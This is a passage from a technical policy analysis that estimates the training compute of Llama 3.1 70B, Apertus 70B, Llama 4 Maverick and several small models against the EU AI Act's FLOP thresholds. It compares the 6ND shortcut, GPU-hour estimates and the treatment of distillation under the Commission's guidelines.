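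The most likely explanation is that the hours cover more than productive training. According to a copy of the model card hosted by NVIDIA, fine-tuning, annotation and evaluation also ran on Meta's production infrastructure. Meta doesn't say whether the hours include that work. If they do, only part of it belongs in a European total, since developers count fine-tuning but may leave out evaluation.

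The 8B model's 1.46 million hours imply an average utilization of 14%, so the average falls from 35% to 25% to 14% as the models get smaller. Side work that doesn't shrink with the model would produce this pattern, and Meta did use the half-trained 8B model for experiments on data quality. But small models can also run less efficiently when a developer spreads them over many chips, because each chip has less to compute between exchanges of data. The published figures can't separate the two causes.

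### When two estimates can't both be accurate enough

Under the Commission's 30% margin, the true total must lie between 0.7 and 1.3 times the reported figure. The shortcut's estimate of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is acceptable if the true total is between 4.4 × 10²⁴ and 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the 50% estimate of 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP is acceptable if it is between 8.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.62 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These ranges don't overlap, so at most one of the two estimates can be within the margin, and neither is if the true total is 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

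Two estimates are compatible only if the higher is at most 1.3/0.7, or 1.86, times the lower. Here the ratio is 1.98. The hardware estimate rises in proportion to the assumed utilisation, so for this model any utilisation above 47% gives a hardware estimate incompatible with the shortcut estimate.

The token count, unlike the test, shows which of the two is wrong. The 50% estimate would be acceptable only if Meta had trained on at least 19 trillion tokens. The shortcut is acceptable up to about 18 trillion, well above the disclosed number, and it also stays within the margin for every architecture-based count in the table. An outsider who knows the parameter and token counts should therefore reject the 50% estimate. Those counts are known to within a few per cent, while the utilisation is a guess from a range of 20% to 60%.

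At 41%, the estimate is 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is acceptable if the true total is above 7.2 × 10²⁴. The shortcut's estimate is acceptable if the true total is no more than 8.2 × 10²⁴. If the true total is 7.5 × 10²⁴, as the count with a full long-context stage suggests, it is within 30% of both estimates, even though they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If Meta used few tokens for the long-context stage and the true total is 6.8 × 10²⁴, only the shortcut's estimate is acceptable.

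Erben and colleagues proposed using the harmonic mean to reconcile two estimates. The harmonic mean of 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 1.25 × 10²⁵ is 8.4 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold and within 30% of all the architecture-based counts. But if 8.4 × 10²⁴ were the true total, both original estimates would fall outside the margin. Averaging makes sense when two methods have errors of similar size, but here one estimate is much better than the other, so it would be better to drop the weaker one.

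### What Meta and outsiders can defend

An outsider with access to all the disclosures can defend estimates from 6.3 to 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which differ by a factor of 1.2. This range excludes estimates that assume utilization of 40% or more, because they conflict with the token count. At 41%, the chips would have processed almost 23 trillion tokens in 7.0 million GPU hours.

Fine-tuning and synthetic data are unlikely to raise the band to the threshold. Meta used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones during post-training. Under the European rules, the compute used to generate any unpublished training data this way counts towards the smaller model's total. Generating a token with the 405B model takes about 8.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so reaching the threshold, a further 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would require about 3 trillion generated tokens, a fifth as many as in pre-training.

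An outsider who knows only the GPU hours, such as a company renting out the chips, can estimate the compute much less precisely. The usual range of utilisation gives estimates from 5.0 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of three, with the threshold of 10²⁵ at the midpoint. The hours are easy to verify with the data centre, but for a model of this size they are not enough to determine which duties apply.

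The methods don't really conflict for a developer in Meta's position, because its logs record the number of tokens processed, the speed at each stage and which jobs used the hours. The guidelines require a provider to sincerely judge its estimate accurate, and a provider that measured 27% utilization can't do that for the 50% estimate. The remaining spread comes from the reporting margin. A true total of 6.8 × 10²⁴, the low end, gives a reporting band of 5.2 to 9.7 × 10²⁴, while the high end of 7.5 × 10²⁴ gives a band of 5.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.08 × 10²⁵. A cautious developer could therefore notify the Commission based on the highest figure even though the true total was below the threshold. All of these figures are above the 10²³ criterion and far below the American threshold.

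### Reproducing the reported total for Apertus 70B

The Swiss team published a total of its own. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, the model's technical report, estimate that training the 70B model on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They also print the short program behind the figure, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The program adds up the operations in one forward pass over a sequence of 4,096 tokens. Multiplying by three for the forward and backward passes, and by the number of sequences, gives:

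| Part of the model | Forward pass, FLOP per token (billion) | Whole run (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices in the 80 layers | 136.9 | 6.16 |
| Output layer | 2.1 | 0.10 |
| Attention between tokens, all pairs | 10.7 | 0.48 |
| Normalisation and similar steps | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| Total | 149.9 | 6.74 |

The result matches the published figure to all three digits. It is 7% above the shortcut, and attention accounts for nearly all of the difference.

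If anything, the figure is slightly high, because the program counts every pair of tokens. Counting only the relevant half gives 6.50 × 10²⁴. The team also stopped tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence, which lowers the useful work further. It can't fall below 6.26 × 10²⁴, the total without any attention between tokens.

To keep the model from memorising texts, the team left about 2% of the tokens out of the training objective. This leaves the amount of computation practically the same, because the chips still process those tokens as context for the others.

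The reported total covers training on sequences of 4,096 tokens. The team then extended the context to 65,536 tokens in four steps. Even if attention between all pairs of tokens is counted, each 100 billion tokens at the full length would add only 1.4% to the total, so reaching the threshold this way would take about 3.5 trillion tokens.

### Four figures for the GPU hours

Apertus ran on GH200 modules, which combine a processor with an Nvidia GPU of the same generation as the H100. Their 16-bit peak speed should therefore be the same 989 trillion FLOP per second that NVIDIA gives for the H100. The public sources support at least four different figures for the hours:

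| Hours (million) | What they cover | Average utilisation for 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Total at an assumed 50% (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 | 15 trillion tokens at the speed measured in scaling tests | 33% | 1.03 × 10²⁵ |
| 6.0 | The main run, without failures, downtime and early slowness | 32% | 1.07 × 10²⁵ |
| 8.8 | 4,096 GPUs for 90 days | 21% | 1.58 × 10²⁵ |
| 10.0 | The language model and research on other models | Not meaningful | 1.78 × 10²⁵ |

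The second figure comes from Hernández-Cano and colleagues, who call it an underestimate because of what it leaves out. The third follows from their estimate that repeating the run, overheads included, would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. Slides from the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) also mention 4,096 GPUs for three months. The last figure, "over 10 million GPU hours", is the investment reported in EPFL's *Apertus* announcement, and it also covers research into other models.

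At 50% utilisation, every row gives a total above the threshold, even though the model's own total is a third below it. The overlap test would not catch the error in the second row. An estimate of 1.07 × 10²⁵ allows true totals as low as 7.5 × 10²⁴, and the shortcut's range extends up to 8.2 × 10²⁴, so the two estimates are compatible. The reproduced total of 6.74 × 10²⁴ is below the overlap and rules out the higher estimate.

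Multiplying 4,096 GPUs by three months also overstates the GPU hours used. The team began with 2,048 GPUs and doubled the number after 4.4 trillion tokens. At the measured speed, the first part would have taken about 34 days and the rest about 41.

Much of the other lost time came from problems with the machine, which added GPU hours without adding operations. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that other users' jobs slowed the shared storage, and that a fault in the graphics driver made the training speed unpredictable until the engineers turned off the feature responsible.

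Failures, by contrast, make the chips repeat work. The team saved the model's state every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full scale. If a failure occurred every four hours, consistent with the "few hours" expected in the technical report, the chips would have repeated about 5% of the training steps. Counting these repeated steps, which the European annex doesn't mention, would raise the total to roughly 7.1 × 10²⁴.

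Apertus 70B, which has nearly the same architecture as Llama 3.1 70B, has an average utilisation of 32% over productive hours and 21% over the planned 90 days. The 25% to 30% for Llama 3.1 70B lies between these values, as expected if Meta's GPU hours include a good deal of unproductive time.

### Replacing the assumed utilisation with a measured speed

In tests on up to 4,096 GPUs, Coles and colleagues measured a sustained speed of about 723 tokens per second per GPU. With this figure, an outsider no longer has to guess the utilisation. Multiplying it by the GPU hours gives the number of tokens processed, and the architecture gives the operations per token:

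723 × 6.0 × 10⁶ × 3,600 = 1.56 × 10¹³ tokens

1.56 × 10¹³ × 4.50 × 10¹¹ = 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The result is 4% above the reported total. If the hardware estimate assumes 50% utilization, the estimates for Apertus range from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 1.7. With the measured speed, they range from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a factor of 1.1, and all are below the threshold.

Measuring speed in tokens also avoids having to match the peak speed to the number format. During the training of the smaller Apertus 8B, the team switched to 8-bit arithmetic, and the speed rose from 6,960 to 8,790 tokens per second per GPU. The operations per token stayed the same, so the calculation works for both periods without a peak speed. The team abandoned the 8-bit format after 300 billion tokens because the training error rose.

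The speed and the hours must cover the same period. Multiplying 723 tokens per second by the 8.8 million hours of the 90-day estimate would give 23 trillion tokens and 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is again above the threshold. The figure of 723 also comes from tests run after the engineers had solved the main problems, so it is probably somewhat higher than the average for the whole run. A developer could remove this ambiguity by publishing the average speed over the same hours it reports.

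The close agreement is only partly independent evidence. The 6 million GPU hours exclude failures and downtime, which suggests that the team calculated them from the training speed rather than taking them from the centre's accounts. Outsiders can still check more than usual, because the technical report plots the speed over the whole run and links to the public training records.

Llama 3.1 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 7.0 million GPU hours, or 595 tokens per second per GPU, which is 18% below the speed measured for Apertus 70B. A published training speed would show how much of Meta's GPU time was spent training. If each GPU processed 875 tokens per second while training (40% utilisation), about a third of the hours went to something else. If each processed only 600, the training itself was slow. The estimate of total training compute would be about the same in both cases, because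 the token count is already public. Publishing the training speed matters most for developers that disclose GPU hours but no token count.

### What the makers of Apertus have said about the European threshold

Apertus's developers present compliance with the AI Act as one of the model's main features, but they don't appear to have stated publicly whether its training compute is above or below 10²⁵ FLOP. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they filtered the training data to comply with the Act's data provisions, among other rules. A comparison table in the CSCS slides marks Apertus as complying with Article 53, which contains the duties for all general-purpose models. Article 55 contains the additional duties for models with systemic risk.

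Apertus 70B's published total of 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP supports treating it as a model without systemic risk, since the threshold is 10²⁵. The Commission allows a reported estimate to be off by up to 30%. If the published total were too low by that much, the true total would be 8.8 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold. If the published total were exactly right, the highest figure the team could report would be 9.6 × 10²⁴, also below it. The choice of estimate within the margin could therefore change the model's status only if later stages of training or repeated steps raised the true total above 7 × 10²⁴.

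Further training could bring Apertus 70B to the threshold. The team chose a learning-rate schedule that doesn't fix the length of the run in advance, and used it to extend training from a planned 9 trillion tokens to 15 trillion, which raised the total from 4.0 to 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The team also meant the schedule to let later training continue from the same model. Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026, according to Hack Apertus, a series of programming events built around the model. If the developers started from the first 70B model's weights, the compute used to train those weights counts towards the new total, and about 7 trillion more tokens would bring that total to the threshold.

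## Llama 4 Maverick: counting the teacher model's computation

Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model that Meta released in April 2025 with downloadable weights. Its own pre-training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the European threshold of 10²⁵. But Meta trained it partly to imitate a much larger teacher model, Llama 4 Behemoth. Running Behemoth over all of Maverick's training data takes 1.27 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which alone exceeds the threshold. Maverick is therefore above the threshold only if the teacher's computation counts towards its total.

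Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), lists 17 billion active parameters out of 400 billion for Maverick and 288 billion out of nearly two trillion for Behemoth. Meta's model card, reproduced in NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct*, lists about 22 trillion training tokens and 2.38 million H100 hours for Maverick. Meta published no total in FLOP, so Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which scores the company's disclosures, gives it no credit for compute.

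### The student on its own

The shortcut gives

6 × 17 × 10⁹ × 22 × 10¹² = 2.24 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The GPU hours give higher figures:

| Method | Estimate (FLOP) | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 2.24 × 10²⁴ | 22% |
| GPU hours at Behemoth's training speed | 3.34 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| GPU hours at an assumed 50% of the 16-bit peak | 4.24 × 10²⁴ | 42% |
| GPU hours at an assumed 50% of the 8-bit peak | 8.48 × 10²⁴ | 85% |

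The second row uses the only speed that Meta disclosed, 390 trillion FLOP per second per GPU for Behemoth in 8-bit arithmetic. That is 20% of the 8-bit peak, about what DeepSeek achieved with DeepSeek-V3. An achieved speed can be used without matching it to a peak, but this one is for Behemoth rather than Maverick. At that speed, Maverick's chips would have processed about 33 trillion tokens instead of 22 trillion.

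The token count also rules out the last two rows. The 16-bit estimate is 1.89 times the shortcut estimate, just above 1.86, the largest ratio possible between two figures that are both within the Commission's 30% margin.

The shortcut leaves out attention, post-training and the vision encoder, the component that turns images into tokens. Meta trained the encoder separately, but its training counts because the annex includes the training behind any weights that a developer builds into a model. Without the teacher's computation, the student is still safely below the 10²⁵ threshold, because these items would together have to add about three and a half times the shortcut's total to reach it. Reinforcement learning alone would have to cover 46 trillion tokens, at ten operations per active parameter for each token.

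### What the teacher computed

Like DeepSeek-V4-Pro in its final distillation, Maverick learned from a teacher's probabilities for the next token, known as soft targets. It also learned from the token that actually comes next in the text. Let *y* be 1 for the actual token and 0 for all others, *p* the teacher's probability for a token and *q* the student's. If the soft target has a weight of *w*, the standard error signal for the student's score on that token is

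*q* − (1 − *w*)·*y* − *w*·*p*.

Every parameter update in which *w* is above zero therefore uses the teacher's output. Meta says its formula changed the weighting of the two targets during training, but doesn't give the schedule.

To produce *p*, the teacher has to run a forward pass over the text, at two operations per active parameter for each token. For all of Maverick's tokens this comes to

2 × 288 × 10⁹ × 22 × 10¹² = 1.27 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

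That is 5.6 times the compute for training Maverick itself. A teacher's passes take more compute than the student's training whenever the teacher has more than three times as many active parameters, and Behemoth has 17 times as many as Maverick. Apart from attention, the estimate of the teacher's compute is an upper limit, because Meta may have used soft targets for only part of the data. If Maverick processed some texts more than once, Meta could also have stored the teacher's probabilities and reused them.

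Meta ran most of these passes as part of Behemoth's own training, which was still under way. Every training step begins with a forward pass that yields the same probabilities, so Meta could reuse them for Maverick with almost no extra computation, a method it calls codistillation. According to Meta, this covered "the majority of the training data used in student training". Meta ran Behemoth separately for new data that it added to Maverick's training.

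If "majority" in this description refers to tokens, the separate teacher passes covered fewer than 11 trillion tokens and took less than 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding this to the shortcut's figure brings Maverick to at most 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reaching the threshold would require counting teacher passes over about 13.5 trillion tokens, or 61% of the data, including some of the shared passes.

Maverick's published 2.38 million GPU hours can't include all of the computation by its teacher model, Behemoth. Training Maverick and running Behemoth over 22 trillion tokens takes 1.49 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. To do that in the published hours, the GPUs would have had to average 88% of their 8-bit peak, more than four times the speed reached in training Behemoth.

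A comparison with Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model with the same 17 billion active parameters, also suggests that Maverick's GPU hours include little of the teacher's work. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of the public material, calculates 8 to 9 million tokens per GPU hour for the two models, with Maverick at the upper end. If Maverick's hours included much teacher work, its figure should be lower than Scout's. This evidence is weak, because Meta trained Scout on longer texts and may have distilled it from Behemoth too.

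### How the European rules treat teacher passes

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines doesn't mention teacher probabilities, but several of its paragraphs could apply.

The exclusion in paragraph 122 for "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" removes Behemoth's training from Maverick's total. If Behemoth processed 30 trillion tokens, the minimum size Meta gives for its overall data mixture, its training took about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The shared forward passes are part of that training, so the exclusion covers them if read literally. It doesn't cover the separate forward passes, because they didn't train Behemoth.

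Teacher probabilities arguably qualify as the unpublished synthetic data that developers must count under paragraph 120, since one model produced them and another trained on them. But the Commission's example is about generating samples and selecting the best, whereas here Behemoth only labelled existing text. Treating these labels as synthetic data would also have the odd result that Meta could remove more than 10²⁵ FLOP from the count by publishing them.

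The general rule in paragraph 119 is the strongest basis for counting the passes, because it includes "any compute directly contributing to parameter updates". The error signal above contains the teacher's probability, so it is hard to deny that the passes contribute. No exclusion applies to the separate passes, and they should count for the same reason as the specialists' passes in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's final distillation.

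The Joint Research Centre's external study also favours counting a teacher's inference when a model is distilled from its soft labels. Erben and colleagues count only the forward passes of a frozen teacher, but they count the training of both models if the two improve each other. Counting both models' training would bring Maverick's total to about 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Behemoth fits neither case, because it was still learning and so was not frozen, and nothing in Meta's account suggests that it learned from Maverick.

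Erben and colleagues' test gives a different answer from their example. Under the test, computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on that model's current state. Behemoth's probabilities for an existing text depend only on Behemoth and the text, not on what Maverick has learned, so Meta could reuse them for another student with the same vocabulary. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro's distillation, the student wrote the text, so the teachers' outputs did depend on its state. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their guidance does not settle how to attribute distillation.

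### Which model the shared passes belong to

| Passes counted for Maverick | Total with 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Separate passes only | up to 8.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Separate passes and half of each shared pass | 8.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵ |
| All passes | up to 1.49 × 10²⁵ |

The third row divides the shared work equally between the two models, but nothing in the annex supports a split. The annex defines cumulative compute separately for each model and sometimes counts the same operations more than once. When a developer builds several models from the same base weights, the full compute of the base counts toward each model. Meta therefore couldn't object to counting the shared passes for Maverick merely because they also count for Behemoth.

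The best argument for including shared passes is that whether a developer must notify the Commission shouldn't depend on scheduling. Suppose two developers train the same student from the same teacher on the same 22 trillion tokens. One waits until the teacher is finished and has to run every forward pass separately, so its total is 1.49 × 10²⁵. The other trains both models together and reports 2.2 × 10²⁴. The two students could be equally capable, but only the first developer would have to notify the Commission. Excluding shared passes therefore lets developers stay under the threshold by changing their training schedule, which has nothing to do with risk.

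According to *llama 4*, a page of notes on the model family, Meta abandoned Behemoth before release because it performed poorly, which strengthens this argument. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. If the shared passes are counted only towards Behemoth, they may never count towards the total of any regulated model, even though they helped train one that Meta released.

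The case for excluding the shared passes is that they are compute used to train a parent model, which the text of the annex specifically excludes, and a specific exclusion normally prevails over the general rule it qualifies. Including them would also undo much of the exclusion. A forward pass is a third of a training step, so a developer that codistilled a student on all of the teacher's data would have to count a third of the teacher's training compute. The Commission could hardly have meant to exempt the training of parent models but count a third of it whenever the two models were trained at the same time.

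The shared passes also required almost no additional computation. Behemoth would have performed them if Maverick had never existed.

The total that includes the teacher's computation, 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, looks too high as a proxy for Maverick's capability. Meta describes Maverick's results on reasoning and coding as comparable to those of a then-recent version of DeepSeek-V3, whose original release took about 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. This comparison suggests that distillation made Maverick better than its own 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would indicate, but not as good as a model trained directly with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The evidence is limited, because developers choose which comparisons to publish and a few benchmarks don't measure everything a model can do.

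The current text is better read as excluding the shared passes, but the separate passes belong in the total. The scheduling argument exposes a flaw in how the Commission wrote the exclusion, though a developer that relies on that wording isn't miscounting.

### A range and an unsettled rule

On that reading, Maverick's outside band runs from 2.2 × 10²⁴ to 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a 3.8-fold spread. Almost all of that spread arises because Meta hasn't disclosed how many tokens it ran Behemoth on separately. Publishing that number could narrow the band to a few per cent. For example, if the new data made up a tenth of Maverick's training tokens, the separate passes took 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the total compute is 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

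The figure of 1.49 × 10²⁵ is better stated separately from this band, as the total that would apply if the Commission decided that shared passes count. It rests on a different choice of what to count, so better measurement would not bring the two totals together. Including it at the top of the band would widen the spread to 6.6 and make Maverick look badly documented, when its parameters and tokens are known about as well as those of Llama 3.1 70B.

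The 30% margin is also too small to account for the difference. If the true total is 2.24 × 10²⁴, Meta may report at most 3.2 × 10²⁴. If it is 1.49 × 10²⁵, the lowest figure Meta may report is 1.15 × 10²⁵, still above the threshold. The margin can change whether the reported figure is above or below the threshold only if the separate passes covered at least about 38% of the data, which would bring the true total to at least 7 × 10²⁴. For example, a true total of 8.6 × 10²⁴ would allow Meta to report up to 1.23 × 10²⁵.

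Under every reading, Maverick's training compute is above the Commission's 10²³ criterion for general-purpose models and below the American threshold of 10²⁶. Even the training compute of Maverick and Behemoth combined is only about half the American threshold.

In Europe, the question also has little immediate effect on Meta. Maverick came out before August 2025, so if it was on the European market by then, Meta has until August 2027 to comply. It isn't clear how far Meta has placed the model on that market. According to *The Llama 4 Herd*, the licence grants no rights in the multimodal Llama 4 models to people or companies based in the European Union, although they may use products that contain the models.

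## Small models and the Commission's own worked examples

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines ends with estimates for eight unnamed models, which the Commission uses to justify its lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. Three of them closely match the published figures for Phi-3-mini, Stable Diffusion 2 and Llama 3.2 1B. If these are the models, recalculating each estimate with the method the Commission didn't use moves all three across the threshold.

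The European Commission estimated six of the models from tokens with the 6ND shortcut and two from GPU hours at an assumed utilisation of 50%. Repeating its calculations gives:

| Model | Parameters (billion) | Input | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10²² |
| B (images) | 1 | 200,000 A100 hours | 1.08 × 10²³ |
| C | 0.6 | 36 trillion tokens | 1.30 × 10²³ |
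| D | 1.54 | 18 trillion tokens | 1.66 × 10²³ |
| E | 1.7 | 36 trillion tokens | 3.67 × 10²³ |
| F | 2.5 | 12 trillion tokens | 1.80 × 10²³ |
| G | 2.6 | 10 trillion tokens | 1.56 × 10²³ |
| H | 1 | 370,000 H100 hours | 6.59 × 10²³ |

These are the Commission's own results, apart from rounding. It lists Model B at 10²³, exactly the threshold, but the criterion requires a value above it.

### Model A: Phi-3-mini

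Phi-3-mini is a language model that Microsoft released in April 2024 and made small enough to run on a phone. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the same 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens as the annex. Replicate, a platform that hosts models, reproduces a model card according to which Microsoft used 512 H100s for 7 days, and NVIDIA's *Small and Mighty* confirms this. At 50% utilisation, the hardware formula gives

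512 × 7 × 86,400 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 = 1.53 × 10²³ FLOP.

This is twice the Commission's estimate and above the threshold. The two figures are too far apart for both to be within 30% of the true total, and the token count shows that the higher one is wrong. At 50% utilisation, the chips would have processed 6.7 trillion tokens, but they processed 3.3 trillion, so their average utilisation was about 25%. Any assumed utilisation above 33% puts the model over the threshold, and 33% is well within the usual range of 20% to 60%.

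The shortcut gives a slightly low estimate because attention takes a larger share of compute in narrow models. Phi-3-mini has 32 layers and a width of 3,072. With a context of 4,096 tokens, counting only the relevant pairs of tokens adds 11% for attention, which gives 8.3 × 10²² FLOP. Counting all pairs gives 9.1 × 10²². An outsider can therefore defend estimates from 7.5 × 10²² to 9.1 × 10²², all below the threshold. But if the true total is 8.3 × 10²², the 30% margin lets Microsoft report anything from 6.4 × 10²² to 1.19 × 10²³.

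Microsoft also released a version for texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Its model card lists the same 7 days of training and 3.3 trillion tokens, so it doesn't show how much extra training the longer context took. If that extra training used full-length texts, about 170 billion more tokens, or 5% of the original number, would bring total training compute to 10²³ FLOP.

The Commission's figure fits only the first release of Phi-3 mini. The June 2024 update, released under the same name, is above the threshold by either method. Microsoft's *Phi 3 mini 4k Instruct* lists 4.9 trillion tokens and 10 days on 512 H100s for the update. The shortcut gives 1.12 × 10²³ FLOP, and the GPU-hours at 50% utilisation give 2.19 × 10²³. The release notes mention only additional post-training data, which is unlikely to account for the 1.6 trillion extra tokens, so Microsoft probably extended the pre-training as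 well.

### Model H: Llama 3.2 1B

Llama 3.2 1B is a small language model that Meta released in September 2024. The model card, Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B*, lists 370,000 H100 hours, exactly the annex's figure, along with 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion training tokens. The shortcut gives

6 × 1.23 × 10⁹ × 9 × 10¹² = 6.6 × 10²² FLOP.

This is a tenth of the Commission's estimate and a third below the threshold. Given the chip-hours, it implies an average utilisation of only 5%. At 50%, Meta's chips would have processed 89 trillion tokens. Even at 20%, the bottom of the usual range, the hours give 2.6 × 10²³, so an outsider who had only the hours would have put the model well above the threshold.

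The shortcut probably doesn't leave out enough compute to explain the difference. The model uses one table for both input and output tokens, so all 1.23 billion parameters take part in multiplications. Attention would have to add 51% to reach the threshold, which is possible if Meta trained for long enough on texts near the model's limit of 128,000 tokens. To explain a tenfold gap, attention would have to take about nine times as much compute as the parameter multiplications.

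A comparison with Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta developed in the same way, suggests that the explanation lies in the GPU hours instead. The larger model has 2.6 times as many parameters but used only 24% more GPU time (460,000 hours in total). If Meta trained both models on 9 trillion tokens, the extra 1.98 billion parameters required 1.07 × 10²³ FLOP and used 90,000 more GPU hours. That corresponds to a utilisation of 33%, close to the 35% average for Llama 3.1 405B.

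On this calculation, about 314,000 hours in each total did not depend on the model's size. Side work or less efficient use of the chips could explain these hours, as with the smaller Llama 3.1 models. A slow step common to both runs, such as loading data, could also explain them, but two models are too few to tell.

Meta also used next-token probabilities from two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, as training targets, but the 370,000 hours don't include generating them. The card lists separately the 86,000 GPU hours which that took. Pruning, which means removing parts of a larger trained network, doesn't explain the hours either. Even training a full 8-billion-parameter network on all 9 trillion tokens would have taken only 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, two thirds of the Commission's estimate.

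### What the pruned weights add

Pruning and distillation affect what belongs in the total. Meta says it used distillation "after pruning to recover performance", but doesn't name the model it pruned in the model card. Llama 3.1 8B is the most likely parent, because it is the smallest model in the previous family and one of the two teachers. Training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

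| What the count includes | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B's own training | 6.6 × 10²² |
| The same with the teachers' hours at an assumed 30% | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Own training and a share of the parent's, for the parameters kept | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| Own training and all of the parent's | 7.9 × 10²³ |

The teachers' passes should count even under the narrower definition for models without systemic risk, because they contribute directly to the parameter updates, as they do for Llama 4 Maverick. Meta used finished models as teachers, so none of these passes were also part of the teachers' own training.

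The 86,000 hours would bring Llama 3.2 1B to the threshold if the chips ran at 11% of peak speed, or 22% if only half of the work was for this model. Meta can't have run the 70B teacher over all the data, because that would take four times as many operations as the chips could perform in those hours. Running the 8B teacher over all of it is only just feasible, as the chips would have to run at 47% of peak speed.

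It is less clear whether the parent's training counts at the lower threshold. The annex's rule on inherited weights refers to cumulative compute, which applies only to the systemic-risk test, so Meta could argue that only the updates made after pruning count towards 10²³. That argument fits the structure of the annex, but it would let a developer train a large model, cut it down and count only the final stage. One could also reply, based on the text, that the parent's training directly updated the parameters that the small model kept.

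If inherited compute counts, the full 7.2 × 10²³ is easier to justify than a share of it. The parameters Meta removed helped determine the values of those it kept, because every update during the parent's training depended on the whole network. Even the share for 1.23 billion parameters, 1.1 × 10²³, is above the threshold by itself.

Llama 3.2 1B is therefore probably above 10²³, as the Commission concluded, but the reason is work that the Commission's calculation leaves out. The Commission's estimate is by coincidence within 30% of the total that includes the parent model's training.

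The guidelines treat the same work differently if another company does it. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. An outside company that pruned and retrained Llama 3.1 8B with 6.6 × 10²² FLOP would have used 9% of the original's compute. Adding the teachers' hours at 50% utilisation would raise this to 30%, still under the limit.

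The company would have to estimate both models in the same way. The modification used 370,000 GPU hours and the original 1.46 million, which gives 25%. If the company instead estimated the modification from GPU hours at 50% utilisation and the original from its token count, it would get 91% and wrongly conclude that it had become a provider. If it couldn't estimate the original's compute at all, the limit would be a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²², and even the token-based figure for the modification would exceed it.

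### Model B: Stable Diffusion 2

Stable Diffusion 2 generates images from text descriptions. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* lists 200,000 hours on A100 chips with 40 GB of memory, as the annex does, but under a heading that refers to version 1. *BK-SDM*, a study of smaller versions of the model by Kim, Song and colleagues (2023), lists 8,334 A100 days (about 200,000 hours) for version 2.1 and 6,250 (150,000 hours) for version 1.4, so the annex's figure most likely belongs to version 2. The parameter counts fit less well, since version 2 has 1.26 billion and version 1 has 1.04 billion.

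The Commission's estimate of 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP is only 8% above the threshold. It assumes 50% utilisation. At 46%, the estimate would be 9.9 × 10²², which is below the threshold. The Commission also rounded the A100's peak speed down from the nominal 312 trillion FLOP per second to 300 trillion. Without that rounding, the estimate would be 1.12 × 10²³ at 50% utilisation and would fall below the threshold at 44%.

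Counting operations gives a far lower figure than any of these. The model learns to remove noise from compressed images, and most of the computation happens in a network called a U-Net. Kim and colleagues report that a forward pass through version 1.4's U-Net takes 339 billion multiply-adds, or 678 billion FLOP, for one 512 × 512 pixel image. Version 2's U-Net has the same arrangement of blocks. Including the backward pass, training on one image of that size takes about 2.0 × 10¹² FLOP.

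Stability AI trained the base model for 550,000 steps on images of 256 × 256 pixels and then for 850,000 steps at 512 × 512, with 2,048 images per step. If each smaller image took a quarter as much compute as a larger one, the U-Net's training took 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, 1/26 of the Commission's estimate.

This leaves out two frozen networks that convert the text and the image into the U-Net's input. Kim and colleagues report that the text encoder and image decoder together use about 1.25 trillion multiply-adds per image. Training uses an image encoder instead of the decoder, but this figure is a reasonable approximation, and including it raises the total to 9.2 × 10²¹. The count relies on measurements of a sister model and may miss some operations, but the base model's training would reach the threshold only if the count were too low by a factor of more than ten.

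The 200,000 hours then imply a utilisation of 2% to 4%. Such a low value suggests either that the software was slow or that the hours include other work. The card lists several later versions of the model, including one for enlarging images that took another 1.25 million steps.

*How We Trained Stable Diffusion for Less than $50k (Part 3)*, by Patel, Yuen and colleagues, describes reproducing the base model in 6.8 days. Spread over 200,000 A100 hours, a budget under $50,000 would have paid less than 25 cents per hour, so the run must have used far fewer hours.

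Stability AI used a pretrained text encoder. If inherited weights count for this threshold, the total should include the compute used to train that encoder, which could still make a difference. The model card doesn't give that figure.

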